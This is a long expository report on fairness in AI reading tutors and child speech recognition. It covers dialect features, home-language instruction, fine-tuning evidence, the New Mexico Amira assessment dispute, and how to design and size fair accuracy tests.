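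Among the African American pupils, six of the ten dialect features that Labov and Baker studied behaved like correct readings, and none behaved like clear misreadings. Leaving the final sound off a past tense such as "rolled" led to no extra errors. When these children dropped the last consonant of words like "told" or "find", as in "col'" for "cold", they went on to make errors more often than after a correct reading but less often than after a clear misreading.

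The dropped consonants may have been a mixture of correct readings and misreadings. If correct readings were followed by one further error on average, clear misreadings by three, and dropped consonants by 1.5, then a quarter of the dropped consonants would be misreadings. The children who dropped the most consonants may also have been weaker readers, who make more errors after any word. Labov and Baker had fewer than six dialect forms per child on average, too few to rule this out by comparing the same child's errors after different kinds of reading.

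They also stress that the method can't settle individual cases. One second-grader read "I told you all about Ray and his bad cat" as "I tol' you all about", got stuck on "Ray" and then read "his" as "has". He may have failed to understand "told" or simply found "Ray" hard.

The same omission can also mean different things for different children. When African American pupils left off a plural s, they read on as well as if they had pronounced it. Pupils who had first learned to read in Spanish made many more errors after leaving it off, which suggests that they had missed the plural. A tutor that accepted every missing s would therefore overlook something some of these pupils need to learn. But it should not choose its rule by a child's recorded ethnicity, because these findings are averages for groups of struggling readers. It would do better to check whether the child drops the same sound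 in conversation, or to ask a comprehension question after the story, such as whether the night was warm or freezing.

### How much the dialect adds to the work of reading

The case for teaching the school form rests partly on Washington and Seidenberg's claim that children who speak African American English have more to learn when they start reading. They have more to learn, for example, in phonics lessons on words such as "gold" and in exercises that ask whether two words end in the same sound. For a child who pronounces "cold" as "cole", it ends in the same sound as "hole". Washington and Seidenberg report that such children may take up to a year longer to master final sounds. Brown and colleagues found that pronunciation differences between the dialects affected children's reading aloud, more so for children who used more of the dialect.

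The account predicts that pattern, but poverty could produce some of it. By Washington and Seidenberg's own figures, nearly all children who use the dialect heavily come from low-income families. *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement* reports that many studies link greater use of the dialect to weaker language and literacy, while a smaller number find the reverse.

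Poverty cannot explain the slower learning in Washington and Seidenberg's computer models, which differed only in pronunciation. But the researchers trained both models to produce the school pronunciation of every word, so the slower learning shows the effect of requiring a second pronunciation while a child is learning to decode. This supports both giving these children more time and letting them read "cold" as "col'" in the meantime.

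Many children also pick up the school variety without special lessons. Johnson, Terry and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of dialect awareness instruction on nonmainstream American English speakers*, review several studies in which pupils used fewer dialect forms in school tasks as they moved through the first grades. Pupils who made this shift tended to make better progress in reading, but Johnson and colleagues say it is unclear whether shifting helps reading or whether each helps the other.

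### Trials of lessons that compare home and school English

In such a lesson, the teacher sets the two varieties side by side and has pupils work out the rule in each. ASCD's *Becoming Adept at Code Switching* describes a lesson on possessives. Pupils look at a sentence about a boy's coat, written without the 's, and work out that the home pattern is "owner + what is owned". They then compare it with the school pattern.

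Johnson and colleagues ran two randomised trials in the south-eastern United States with pupils in grades 2 to 4 who still used some home English in school tasks. In the first trial, which 116 pupils finished, one group compared home and school English for 15 to 20 minutes a day, four days a week, for four weeks. A second group practised the same school forms without any mention of home English, and a third had ordinary lessons. On a task that asked pupils to rewrite sentences as a schoolbook would print them, the comparison group gained 0.69 standard deviations more than the group that had ordinary lessons, and the practice group gained 0.34 more. This is good evidence that comparing the two varieties teaches the school forms better than practising those forms alone.

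The second trial had 374 pupils and lasted eight weeks. Its results at the end were:

| Measure | Comparison lessons | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting task, average score | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Choosing the right word form in a passage, average score | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Home-English features per 100 words of a story | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reading comprehension, two versions of the test | 91.9 and 92.0 | 93.1 and 93.3 |

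The lessons had a very large effect on the task they trained and smaller effects on grammar and free writing. Johnson and colleagues also report a benefit of 0.18 standard deviations for reading comprehension, but the pupils who had the lessons finished about a tenth of a standard deviation behind the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The reported benefit comes from a statistical model that links the lessons to better rewriting, and better rewriting to better reading. The second link is a correlation among pupils, which may exist because good readers also tend to be good at rewriting sentences, even if the lessons did not improve reading.

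Johnson and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with similar results. Fogel and Ehri taught 89 American pupils for a total of at most 45 minutes. Those who practised turning dialect sentences into school English did better at it than those who only read examples or heard the rules explained. In Cyprus, pupils who spent 20 minutes a day for three months translating from the local dialect into Standard Modern Greek used less dialect in class. Johnson and colleagues don't mention a gain in reading for either experiment.

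*An Efficacy Study of Toggle Talk* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2017) describes a plan for a much larger trial with beginning readers. The trial would randomly assign 20 Maryland schools to a comparison curriculum or ordinary teaching, and test how well about 2,000 African American children in kindergarten and first grade decode words. Maher's list of publications, *Research*, dates the article with the trial's results to 2025. Those results should carry more weight than the two smaller trials in a decision about a reading tutor, because the larger trial involves younger children and measures decoding itself.

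### Whether the comparison still ranks the varieties

Some linguists object that such lessons rank the two varieties, even when the teacher introduces them politely. Pupils in the trials by Johnson and colleagues learned that people wear informal clothes to the park and formal clothes to a wedding, and that home English is for friends on the playground and school English for people in authority. A child could reasonably conclude that her family's speech is unfit for anything important. Almost every exercise also has the child change the home form into the school form, so only the child, not the listener, has to adapt.

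Maher, Mazzei and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Approaches to "Appropriateness"*, report the related criticism that these curricula do little about the racism behind the ranking. They surveyed 40 teachers in the Maryland trial. Attitudes to dialect improved over the year, but just as much among teachers who did not use the curriculum. In interviews, some who did use it had become more accepting of the dialect outside academic settings, which a critic would say keeps the ranking in place.

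Washington and Seidenberg accept much of this. They describe the effort of monitoring one's own speech, and college students who stay silent for fear of "saying it wrong". Like Morton, they answer that examiners and employers already rank the varieties, and that a child who never learns the school variety bears the consequences of that ranking alone. This is a strong reason to offer lessons in the school variety, but not to count "col'" as a misreading. Given the trial results here, the argument is stronger for writing than for reading.

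A tutor could also address part of the objection through the exercises it sets. In the larger trial, pupils learned to put quotation marks around home English when a character in their story spoke it. The home form is correct in that exercise, and a tutor could give the exercise to the whole class, including children who speak the standard variety at home.

### Whether a tutor should speak the dialect back

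A tutor could use a child's dialect as well as accept it. Children who are still learning the school variety have to use some of their attention to follow the teacher's speech, and hearing a familiar dialect might leave them more for the lesson.

But in the 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, speakers of non-standard varieties found ChatGPT's replies especially prone to stereotyping when it imitated their writing. Its training text may be part of the reason. Washington and Seidenberg point out that people who don't speak a dialect often imitate it for humour, and training text taken from web pages will include plenty of that. The 2024 study had adults judge models that are now old, so a current tutor might do better, and children might react differently.

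Not every African American child uses the dialect, so even a tutor that imitated it better would be guessing who a child is if it switched after hearing a few words or reading a roster. For now, the safer design is a tutor that understands the dialect and answers in its ordinary voice. Where families want to hear the dialect, the developer could add stories recorded by people who speak it.

### Learning in the home language first

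With whole languages the choice is larger, because a tutor that works only in the national language may leave a child unable to follow the lesson at all. Schools in many countries begin in the home language and bring in the second one later. (Some linguists have proposed something similar for dialects. *Dialect Readers Revisited* discusses reading books written in the child's own variety.)

In a strong test of this, Slavin and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned Spanish-speaking kindergarteners in the United States to lessons that began in Spanish and moved to English, or to lessons in English from the start. In first grade, the children who began in Spanish were ahead in Spanish and behind in English. By fourth grade, the two groups read English about equally well. In South Africa, Taylor and von Fintel (2016) compared results within schools as they changed their language of instruction.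 Pupils taught in their home language for the first three grades later did better in English than pupils taught in English throughout. That study was not randomised, but it covers schools more like those where tutors in local languages are scarce.

Neither study involved an AI tutor, but together they suggest that early teaching in the home language does little or no harm to a child's second language by the end of primary school, and may help it. So a school that teaches beginners in Zulu has no good reason to switch them to English just because the available tutor uses it. It could also easily make the switch without noticing, since twenty minutes a day with the tutor adds up to 60 hours of English reading practice over a 36-week school year. The school could keep the English tutor for English lessons or older pupils, and leave first reading to a teacher.

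The American results are more favourable to an English-only tutor, since children taught in English from the start ended up reading English as well as the others did. But a tutor that questions a child only in English can still mistake weak English for weak maths. State tests have the same problem. Najarro (2026), in *Why Standardized Tests in English Fall Short for English Learners*, reports that 35 states and the District of Columbia offered tests in pupils' home languages in 2025, up from 31 states in 2020. But most English learners have their lessons mainly in English, so a child may know a topic only by its English terms. When a child gets an answer wrong, a tutor can ask again in the other language, which a printed test can't do.

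### Who should decide

Developers currently make most decisions about which pronunciations and languages a tutor accepts and teaches, usually before any school has seen the product. Curriculum Associates would let the teacher overrule a score. This works when the teacher knows the dialect, but Joey's teacher would presumably have used the override to mark "skreet" wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues would let speakers decide, but speakers disagree. In the late 1990s, the Oakland, California, school district decided that children who spoke African American English should receive the services meant for learners of English as a second language. According to Johnson and colleagues, teachers and families, as well as politicians and the press, protested and forced the district to change course. The teachers Maher and colleagues interviewed felt a similar conflict. They thought the standard variety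 would be useful to their pupils but knew that many would want to keep their own.

The developer should work with linguists and speakers of the dialect to set the rule for what counts as a misreading, publish it, and let teachers correct individual scores. The rule should not depend on a family's or a teacher's taste, because a reading score has to mean the same thing in every classroom. Parents and teachers should be able to change whether a child takes lessons in the school variety and which language the tutor explains things in, since both depend on what the family wants for the child and what the school teaches. The way a tutor voices a dialect affects everyone who speaks it, so the developer should get speakers' agreement before children hear the voice.

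## What reduces the gaps

Developers can try several remedies for the children whom a tutor serves badly, but only fine-tuning a recogniser on children's speech has much evidence from children behind it. Even fine-tuning usually leaves some groups with more errors than others. This table ranks five remedies by how well researchers have tested them with children:

| Remedy | Evidence from children | Effect on gaps between groups of children |
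|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on children's speech | Recordings in several languages | Fewer extra errors for non-native speakers of Dutch, but a higher ratio |
| Building for one language and setting | 60 Malian readers and ten classroom trials | Serves a neglected language, with no comparison by dialect |
| Passing doubtful verdicts to a teacher | Dutch and English recordings | Untested by accent, and could send one group to review more often |
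| Training a model to ignore accent | A few studies, one on a different task | No figures found |
| Instructing the language model in English | None | Untested |

### Fine-tuning on children's speech

Holmes lists results from a team that fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on recordings of children speaking English:

| Children | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 78% | 31% |
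| British | 74% | 3% |
| Italian | 35% | 4% |
| Swedish | 30% | 7% |
| Chinese | 29% | 14% |
| American (science tutoring) | 25% | 12% |

A remedy can help two groups a great deal and still widen the gap between them. Every group gained here, but the gap between the German and British children grew from 4 points to 28.

The British figures come from Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition*. The models are old now, but the paper is still useful because it shows how misleading a single error rate can be. Anyone who saw only the 74% would probably blame the British accent. Three other results in the paper make that unlikely:

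- A version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned from adults reading audiobooks had an error rate of only 8.6% on the same British recordings.
- Two versions of Whisper of the same size had error rates of 81% and 35%. The better one had learned only from English.
- Fine-tuning large-v2 on American children alone cut its error rate from 74% to 11%, although those children could hardly have taught it a British accent.

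Most of the problem therefore came from how Whisper handled this collection of recordings. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 160% on it, so it must have added many words that nobody had said. Ten hours of training on similar British recordings lowered large-v2's error rate to 3%, but raised its error rate on a third collection, of American children reading aloud, from 12.7% to 15.2%.

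The 2023 paper included no German children, so the German figure probably comes from the team's follow-up, *Exploring native and non-native English child speech recognition with whisper* (Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, fine-tuning on only a tenth of each new non-native collection cut error rates by 29 to 89% compared with earlier results. The recordings may also explain part of the German figure, because the German children's starting error rate was more than twice the Swedish children's even though the two languages are related.

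*Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations* (2024) found a similar effect in recordings of autism assessments. Fine-tuning Whisper on the adults' speech alone cut the children's error rate from 54% to 46%, and fine-tuning on the children's speech did no better. The researchers suspect the model was learning the sound of the recording equipment. The adults' error rate fell more, from 27% to 13%, so the gap between adults and children grew.

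The most direct evidence on accent comes from the Netherlands. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, fine-tuning cut the error rate from 26% to 5% for children who were native speakers and from 38% to 11% for those who were not. The difference between the groups halved, from 12 percentage points to 6, but the ratio of their error rates rose from 1.5 to 2.2. Ezema and colleagues found a similar drop in the difference among adult tutors, from 12 points to 7. The difference matters more than the ratio in a lesson, and by that measure fine-tuning worked. In 100 words, a non-native child would meet 27 fewer errors, compared with 21 fewer for a native speaker.

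### Newer results, and how far they carry over

Recognisers without this training still perform poorly on children's speech, according to tests on four collections in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026). Wetstone's employer, DrivenData, held a data science competition on children's speech in 2026. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz) describes a collection of more than 515 hours of speech from English-speaking children, with transcripts checked by hand. All three winners of the main contest fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Their error rates of 19 to 20% were less than half those of Whisper and of KidWhisper, a version of Whisper already fine-tuned on children's speech. The best solutions cost only an estimated $50 to $250 in computing time to train, so the recordings are a much bigger obstacle than the computing.

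DrivenData then trained the winning approach on more data and released the model. According to DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, the model's error rate is 31% at ages 3 and 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11, and 5% from age 12. The company also breaks the results down by race, sex and speech disorder, but not by dialect or home language, so a school with many English learners would still have to run its own test.

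Entries in the main contest had to transcribe the words a child meant to say, leaving out errors and hesitations. That suits a tutor that asks a child why a puddle froze. In a reading tutor, it could hide the mistakes the tutor is meant to find, because a model trained to leave out errors may transcribe a misread word as the printed one. DrivenData's second model transcribes the sounds a child makes, which is closer to what a reading tutor needs, but it still gets 32% of sounds wrong for children aged 5 to 7.

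Two other results suggest caution about any single figure. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, a fine-tuned Whisper had an error rate of 5.5% on clean recordings of Dutch children. The same model's error rate was 70% on noisier recordings, mostly of single words, from third-graders who were still learning to read. *Mići Princ* (2026), a study of the Chakavian dialect of Croatian, found that fine-tuning removed 63% of word errors for two speakers whose voices were in the training data, but only 40 to 45% for two whose voices were not. A company that tests its tutor on the same children it trained on will overstate how well the tutor works for other children.

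### A reading tutor for Bambara

For a low-resource language, a developer may have to collect the recordings, adapt the recogniser and build the app in the same project, as Dembele and colleagues did in Mali. They recorded 55 hours of speech from 60 children aged 9 to 18, most of them teenagers, reading from 22 Bambara schoolbooks. Early on, only 71% of the data was usable. This rose to 92% after the team made improvements, including changing the app so that children read one phrase at a time and could hear it first.

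They then fine-tuned two recognisers already trained on about 130 hours of other Bambara speech. On 11 new children reading 11 new books, the better one's error rate fell from 42% to 22%. Nearly all of that gain came from 1.6 hours of recordings, with one reading of each passage. Adding 45.6 hours of other children reading the same passages lowered the error rate only from 23% to 22%. The extra readings cut the smaller recogniser's error rate from 93% to 40%, but it remained much worse. A team with little money would probably do better to record new texts than to collect more readings of the old ones.

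The better recogniser runs offline on a phone and processes eight seconds of speech in under a second. Teachers and children in Bamako tried the app in ten classroom trials. The results of nine trials supported continued use of the app, although minor problems came up in eight of those nine.

Fine-tuning cut the error rate for children under 10 from 56% to 29%, which is still well above the rate for older children. No child under 10 took part in the classroom trials, which recorded how teachers and children reacted to the app and don't show whether anyone's reading improved. The published error rates also don't show how often the app rejects a correctly read word. Still, this is the only remedy here that researchers took from collecting recordings to testing in a classroom, and they did so in a language that most tutors don't cover.

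### Passing doubtful verdicts to a teacher

A developer can also have the software give a verdict only when it is likely to be right, and send the other recordings to a teacher. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, tested a simple rule for this. Two versions of Whisper transcribe the child, and the software accepts the reading as correct only if both transcripts match the printed text exactly. The last row here is calculated from the others:

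| | Dutch children | English-speaking children |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that contained a mistake | 54.4% | 6.7% |
| Readings that the rule accepted | 26.6% | 55.9% |
| Accepted readings that were wrong | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct readings that the rule accepted | 57% | 59% |

The rule gives few wrong verdicts, which is impressive given how often Whisper fails with children. But about four in ten correct readings would still go to the teacher. The rule also never marks a reading as wrong, so a struggling reader would depend on the teacher for nearly everything.

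The rule accepted twice as many readings in English as in Dutch, almost entirely because the English-speaking children made fewer mistakes. A higher rate of referral to the teacher alone therefore does not show that software treats a group unfairly. It is fairer to compare referral rates among children who read correctly.

Poor recording quality made a large difference in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, which applied a similar rule to the clean and the noisy Dutch recordings. Children had misread about half of the items in both sets, but the rule accepted 42% of the clean recordings and 18% of the noisy ones. That works out at about 90% of the correct readings in the clean set and under 40% in the noisy set.

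Neither study compared accents, but a single cutoff could affect speakers with different accents in the same way. Suppose a tutor sends the teacher any reading with a confidence score below 80. Correct readings average 90 in group A and 82 in group B, whose accent was rarer in the training data. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, the teacher would have to check 11% of group A's correct readings and 40% of group B's.

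If the teacher checks the referred readings during the lesson, group B loses little and avoids many false corrections. If she leaves them until Friday or never checks them, those children wait for feedback on work they did well, or never get it. Lowering group B's cutoff to 72 would even out the referrals but let more misreadings through. To choose sensibly between these cutoffs, a developer needs human-scored readings from both groups.

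Spontaneous speech has no printed text to match, so Lathouwers and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for repetitions and words that did not fit. Together with a check for agreement between the two recognisers, this method accepted 40.5% of Dutch sentences and 21.0% of English ones, and 2 to 3% of the accepted transcripts contained an error. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't identify a correct transcript of an ungrammatical sentence. This is a problem for dialect speakers, because a language model may flag "This my backpack" as a transcription error and send a correct transcript to the teacher.

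### Training a model to ignore accent

Fine-tuning adds voices to a recogniser's training. Another method tries to stop the recogniser from registering whose voice it is. Shrivastava, Speights and Pathak, in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, compare it to a contest between two students. One transcribes speech, and the other tries to guess the speaker's age or accent from the first student's notes. The first student has to get the words right while giving nothing away. In software, it works like this:

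1. The encoder turns the recording into an internal representation, which plays the part of the notes.
2. The decoder produces words from the representation, and a small extra network uses it to guess the speaker's accent.
3. The training program measures both sets of errors. For every adjustable number in the networks, it calculates a gradient, which shows how much raising that number would increase each error.
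4. The extra network adjusts its own numbers to guess better.
5. Before the accent gradient reaches the encoder, a gradient reversal layer flips its sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes guessing harder.

Each number in the encoder therefore changes by

change = −η × (g_words − λ × g_accent)

Here g_words and g_accent are the two gradients, η is the step size, and λ is the weight given to hiding the accent. When λ is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

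Hiding the accent can make the transcript worse, because the same sounds can carry both the word and the accent. Suppose that for one number g_words is −2 and g_accent is −3, so raising it would improve both the transcript and the accent guess. With λ at 0.5, the bracket is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the number still rises, though slowly. With λ at 1, the bracket is −2 + 3 = 1, so the number falls and the transcript gets worse. For example, a recogniser that has detected a child's Spanish vowels can use them to work out that a word that sounds close to "beat" is "bit", and hiding the accent could remove that clue.

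Shrivastava and colleagues tried the method with Whisper and say it leads to fewer errors, but they give no error rates. *Learning domain invariant representations for child-adult classification from speech* (2019) tested gradient reversal and a related method on recordings of children, and reported relative improvements of up to 13%. But the task was to tell children's voices from adults', so the result is weak evidence about transcribing a child with an accent. A survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), notes that the standard method treats every moment of a recording alike, so it can fail to remove accent cues from the moments where they are concentrated. The survey also cites a study in which the method made software worse at recognising the same speaker at different ages. For now, a developer with a limited budget has better reason to spend it on recordings than on this method.

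### Instructions in English, lessons in another language

Better speech recognition does nothing for a language model that explains fractions badly in Telugu. One cheap remedy is to write the developer's instructions in English and have the model work with the child's language. Gupta and colleagues tested this on three of their teaching tasks. Averaged over six languages and six models, the models scored 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones. The averages for each task are calculated from their results:

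| Task | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a misconception | 92.6% | 85.3% |
| Choosing feedback | 34.8% | 27.7% |
| Grading translations | 87.5% | 85.7% |

Much of the advantage of English instructions comes from a few cases where a model did far worse with translated ones. Mistral spotted 89.7% of misconceptions in Telugu with English instructions and 35.5% with Telugu ones, while GPT-4o averaged 95.5% across the six languages either way. In grading translations, four of the six models did better with translated instructions. The researchers translated the instructions by machine and then checked them, so instructions that a Telugu teacher wrote from scratch might work better.

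English instructions also let an English-speaking developer read the model's reasoning and spot mistakes. But they don't solve the most serious problem, giving away the answer, which GPT-4o did often in Telugu even with English instructions. No children took part in the study, and newer models may follow instructions in Telugu much better, so a developer should test both English and Telugu instructions with the model it plans to use.

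### What it takes to record children

The best evidence is for fine-tuning, which depends on recordings that are hard to get. Holmes asks whether developers could use children's speech from YouTube. This would be cheap, but he doubts that children can meaningfully consent to AI training or that the recordings would represent the classrooms where schools most need the software.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers companies that collect personal information, including voice recordings, online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 to include voiceprints, and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes it made that year. A company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent to collect such data, and separate consent to pass it to another company for anything that is not integral to the service.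 The Commission says that training AI is not integral. The company also can't keep the data indefinitely.

Retention limits protect children but conflict with how researchers use recordings. Jain and colleagues used British recordings from PF-Star, a European project that ran from 2002 to 2004, according to *Non-native children speech recognition through transfer learning* (2018). Children recorded at nine or ten are now in their early thirties, and researchers still use their recordings to train recognisers. A parent who withdraws consent can have a recording deleted, but this does not remove what a finished model has already learned from it.

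Controlled access is one compromise. According to TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*, participants in the DrivenData competition had to create an account, submit a request and wait for approval to get training data from TalkBank, an archive of recorded speech. DrivenData also planned to train its final models on sensitive recordings and release only the models. Other developers could then use the models without access to the recordings, but they couldn't check whether the transcripts treated a dialect fairly.

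Synthetic speech could reduce the need for recordings. One winner in the competition's noisy classroom category used Claude to list single words that speech therapists use in assessments, then used a speech generator to read them aloud for training. The published account doesn't show how much of the gain came from the synthetic voices and how much from fine-tuning. Other competitors altered real recordings by shifting the pitch, stretching the timing or adding noise. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* cites a 2022 experiment that altered recordings to help with children's dialects, and puts the benefit at about 15%.

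Synthetic voices are probably most useful for adding rare words and background noise. They are a doubtful substitute for recordings of children whom nobody has recorded, because a speech generator also learns from recordings. If its training data includes few seven-year-olds who speak African American English, it may produce speech that sounds like an adult imitating one, and a recogniser trained on that speech could learn the imitation. Developers would need real recordings of those children to check for this, though far fewer than they would need for training.

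## Who should test a tutor, and what a sound test requires

New Mexico made an AI reading assessment mandatory before it had a formal process for evaluating such tools. The dispute that followed has mostly been about privacy and does not seem to have led to a public test of how the software scores children with different accents.

### The dispute in New Mexico

The state's schools had been using a reading test from Istation, a company that merged with Amira Learning in 2024. From the 2025–26 school year, the state's Public Education Department required all public school pupils in kindergarten to second grade to take the Amira assessment three times a year, and monthly if they could not yet read proficiently. In *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for state legislators, Ortiz (2026) found it unclear how the department had vetted the product. The state had no purchasing standards for AI tools.

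Some teachers reported wrong scores, especially for children with a foreign accent or a speech disorder, according to Government Technology. The company and state agencies maintained that the software was as accurate as human scorers.

On July 30, 2026, Santa Fe's superintendent paused use of Amira. Parents there feared that the company was keeping children's voices to train commercial products, according to *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026). Los Alamos also stopped using Amira, citing security and accuracy, and switched to DIBELS, in which a teacher listens to the child. On August 4, the department let districts use paper tests or apply for a waiver to use another assessment.

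Albuquerque, the largest district, kept Amira despite a petition with nearly 800 signatures. According to Jones, a local reporter, the company deleted the district's old recordings, and the district promised to delete new assessment recordings within 48 hours. According to Willis (2026), in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future*, Las Cruces also had its old recordings deleted, and board members questioned the test's reliability.

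In late August, 35 lawmakers from both parties wrote to the department. They wanted parental consent before any recording and asked who was checking that the software stayed accurate as the company trained it on new data. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, reported that 18 districts and charter schools had chosen other tests by September 1. The state has 89 districts and about 100 charter schools. Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*, reported that Amira Learning disputed the lawmakers' concerns about changing accuracy and student data.

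The state still requires an assessment three times a year, but districts can choose an alternative to Amira. The department has invited proposals for future tests. According to *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026), the department proposed a student privacy rule in November that would allow some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts.

### Complaints about privacy and about accuracy

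The critics did not all object to the same thing:

| Who complained | About privacy | About accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Some teachers | – | Wrong scores, especially with foreign accents or speech disorders |
| Parents in Santa Fe | Storage and commercial use of recordings | – |
| Los Alamos district | Storage of recordings and access to them | Accuracy in general |
| Albuquerque petitioners | Biometric privacy | Possible bias against non-native speakers |
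| 35 lawmakers | Consent and protection of data | Accuracy that changes as the model changes |

Most of the concessions so far concern privacy, and one of them, deleting recordings, makes accuracy harder to check. Once a district deletes a recording, nobody can listen to it to check whether the child said "cold" or "coal". A district could ask parents for permission to keep a small sample for testing and delete the rest.

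The department also replied that Amira is not a chatbot or a generative AI system. That may reassure parents who worry about what a chatbot might say to a child, but it is irrelevant to whether the software marks a correct reading wrong.

Amira Learning's main argument on accuracy is that English learners did better after the state switched from a keyboard test to Amira. The share of English learners classed as struggling readers fell from 54% to 40%, while the share of other pupils fell from 29% to 24%. The company argues that a bias against accents would have had the opposite effect. But the two tests may set different standards, and the company says it is still refining how it sets grade levels. The proficiency figures also cover 79,851 pupils in one year and 59,075 in the next.

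The company says the gap in proficiency narrowed in every grade. In kindergarten, where it says spoken tasks count heavily, that depends on the measure:

| Kindergarten pupils rated proficient | Keyboard test | Amira |
|---|---|---|
| English learners | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| Other pupils | 31.4% | 40.3% |
| English learners' rate as a share of the others' | 33% | 41% |
| Difference | 21.0 points | 23.6 points |

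The difference shrank in the other five grades, which is mildly encouraging, but the figures don't show whether any child got the right score.

A similar problem affects the state's dyslexia figures. In the opinion article *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap, a former Google executive, reports that Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the old screener. He infers that the old test had mislabelled many children whose first language was not English. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show how many of the flagged children have dyslexia. If 150 of every 1,000 children have it, the 167 whom Amira flags could include 140 of them or only 70. To find out, a specialist would have to assess some of the children, including some whom the software passed.

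### What to record, score and publish

A sound test uses recordings of the children who will use the tutor, made in their own classrooms on the school's headsets. The tutor Amira flags poor recordings for a teacher to review. Leaving those out shows how the software performs under good conditions, but may hide a problem if one group's recordings are flagged more often. It is better to report results with and without the flagged recordings, and the share flagged in each group.

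Two people who know the children's accent or dialect should score each recording independently, using a written rule for what counts as a misreading. They should not see the software's score, because it could sway them on doubtful words. The company behind Amira cites as evidence of fairness that teachers who rescored the software's results made about as many corrections for English learners as for others. But a teacher who starts from the software's score may leave its mistakes uncorrected.

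The tester should then publish the false alarm and miss rates for each group, along with the software version and the date. The lawmakers' worry about changing accuracy is reasonable because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Amira Learning says it checks every new version by race, English learner status and age. An outside tester could do the same with a fixed set of recordings, under a contract that lets the company score the recordings but not keep or train on them.

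### How many children a test needs

Suppose a tutor wrongly rejects 4% of correctly read words in one group and 6% in another. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists. If every word were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. With rates of 0.04 and 0.06, n is about 1,860 words.

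That would be only 19 children reading 100 words each. But words from the same child are not independent, because software that mishears a child once is more likely to mishear that child again. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of words per child and ρ is the correlation between errors within a child. With 100 words and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. The test then needs about 11,070 words from each group, or 111 children.

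Longer readings are a poor substitute for more children:

| Correctly read words per child | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 182 |
| 100 | 111 |
| 500 | 97 |

However much each child read, the test would need at least 93 children per group. The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption, and testers should check it with a small pilot. If the correlation were 0.2, the test would need 387 children per group instead of 111.

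Misses need a separate calculation, because only misread words count. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 independent misread words per group. If each child misreads five words, the test needs 70 children per group at the same correlation of 0.05. If each child misreads only one, it needs 291. Testers should therefore include plenty of weaker readers or choose harder passages.

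A state could manage this much scoring. If each reading takes five minutes to score and two people score it, two groups of 111 children require 37 hours of work. A single school is unlikely to have enough children. With 30 children in each group, a test could reliably detect a gap as large as 4% versus about 8%, but would often miss smaller ones.

### Choosing fair comparisons

Even a large test can mislead if the groups it compares differ in other ways. Herron and colleagues show this with Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 adults. At first, men's error rates looked about twice as high as women's. The difference disappeared when the team compared men and women who matched on the other recorded traits, such as ethnicity and first language. But Black speakers had higher error rates in every such comparison.

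In the same data, non-native speakers often seemed to be understood better than native speakers. When native speakers were separated by ethnicity, only the Black native speakers were understood worse. A school that compares English learners with all other pupils could make the same mistake. If the software also handles African American English badly, the comparison group will have a high error rate too, and English learners will appear to be treated fairly. The Texas study of Amira has a related weakness, because it combines speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Russian and other languages into one group.

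Herron and colleagues also recommend calculating each speaker's error rate before averaging across the group. Suppose one child reads 900 words with a 2% error rate and nine others read 100 words each with a 10% error rate. Pooling all the words gives an error rate of 6%, while averaging the children's rates gives 9.2%, which better describes what a typical child experiences.

They suggest leaving out speakers with unusually high error rates, who may have some individual trait unrelated to the group. This suits research better than schools. In a school test, those speakers are the children for whom the tutor works worst, and the tester should report how many there are.

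### Auditing a tutor that converses

A chatbot can give many acceptable answers to one question, so its errors are harder to count. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, propose that the auditor write questions in standard English, produce versions with the grammar of other dialects, and compare how well the chatbot answers each version. This measures whether the product works equally well for users of different dialects, rather than whether the underlying model associates a dialect with unflattering words.

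When tested with the method, Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave worse answers to questions in several less favoured dialects. For example, it could answer "Is this jacket machine washable?" but often failed when the question left out "is". Typing errors widened the gap between dialects.

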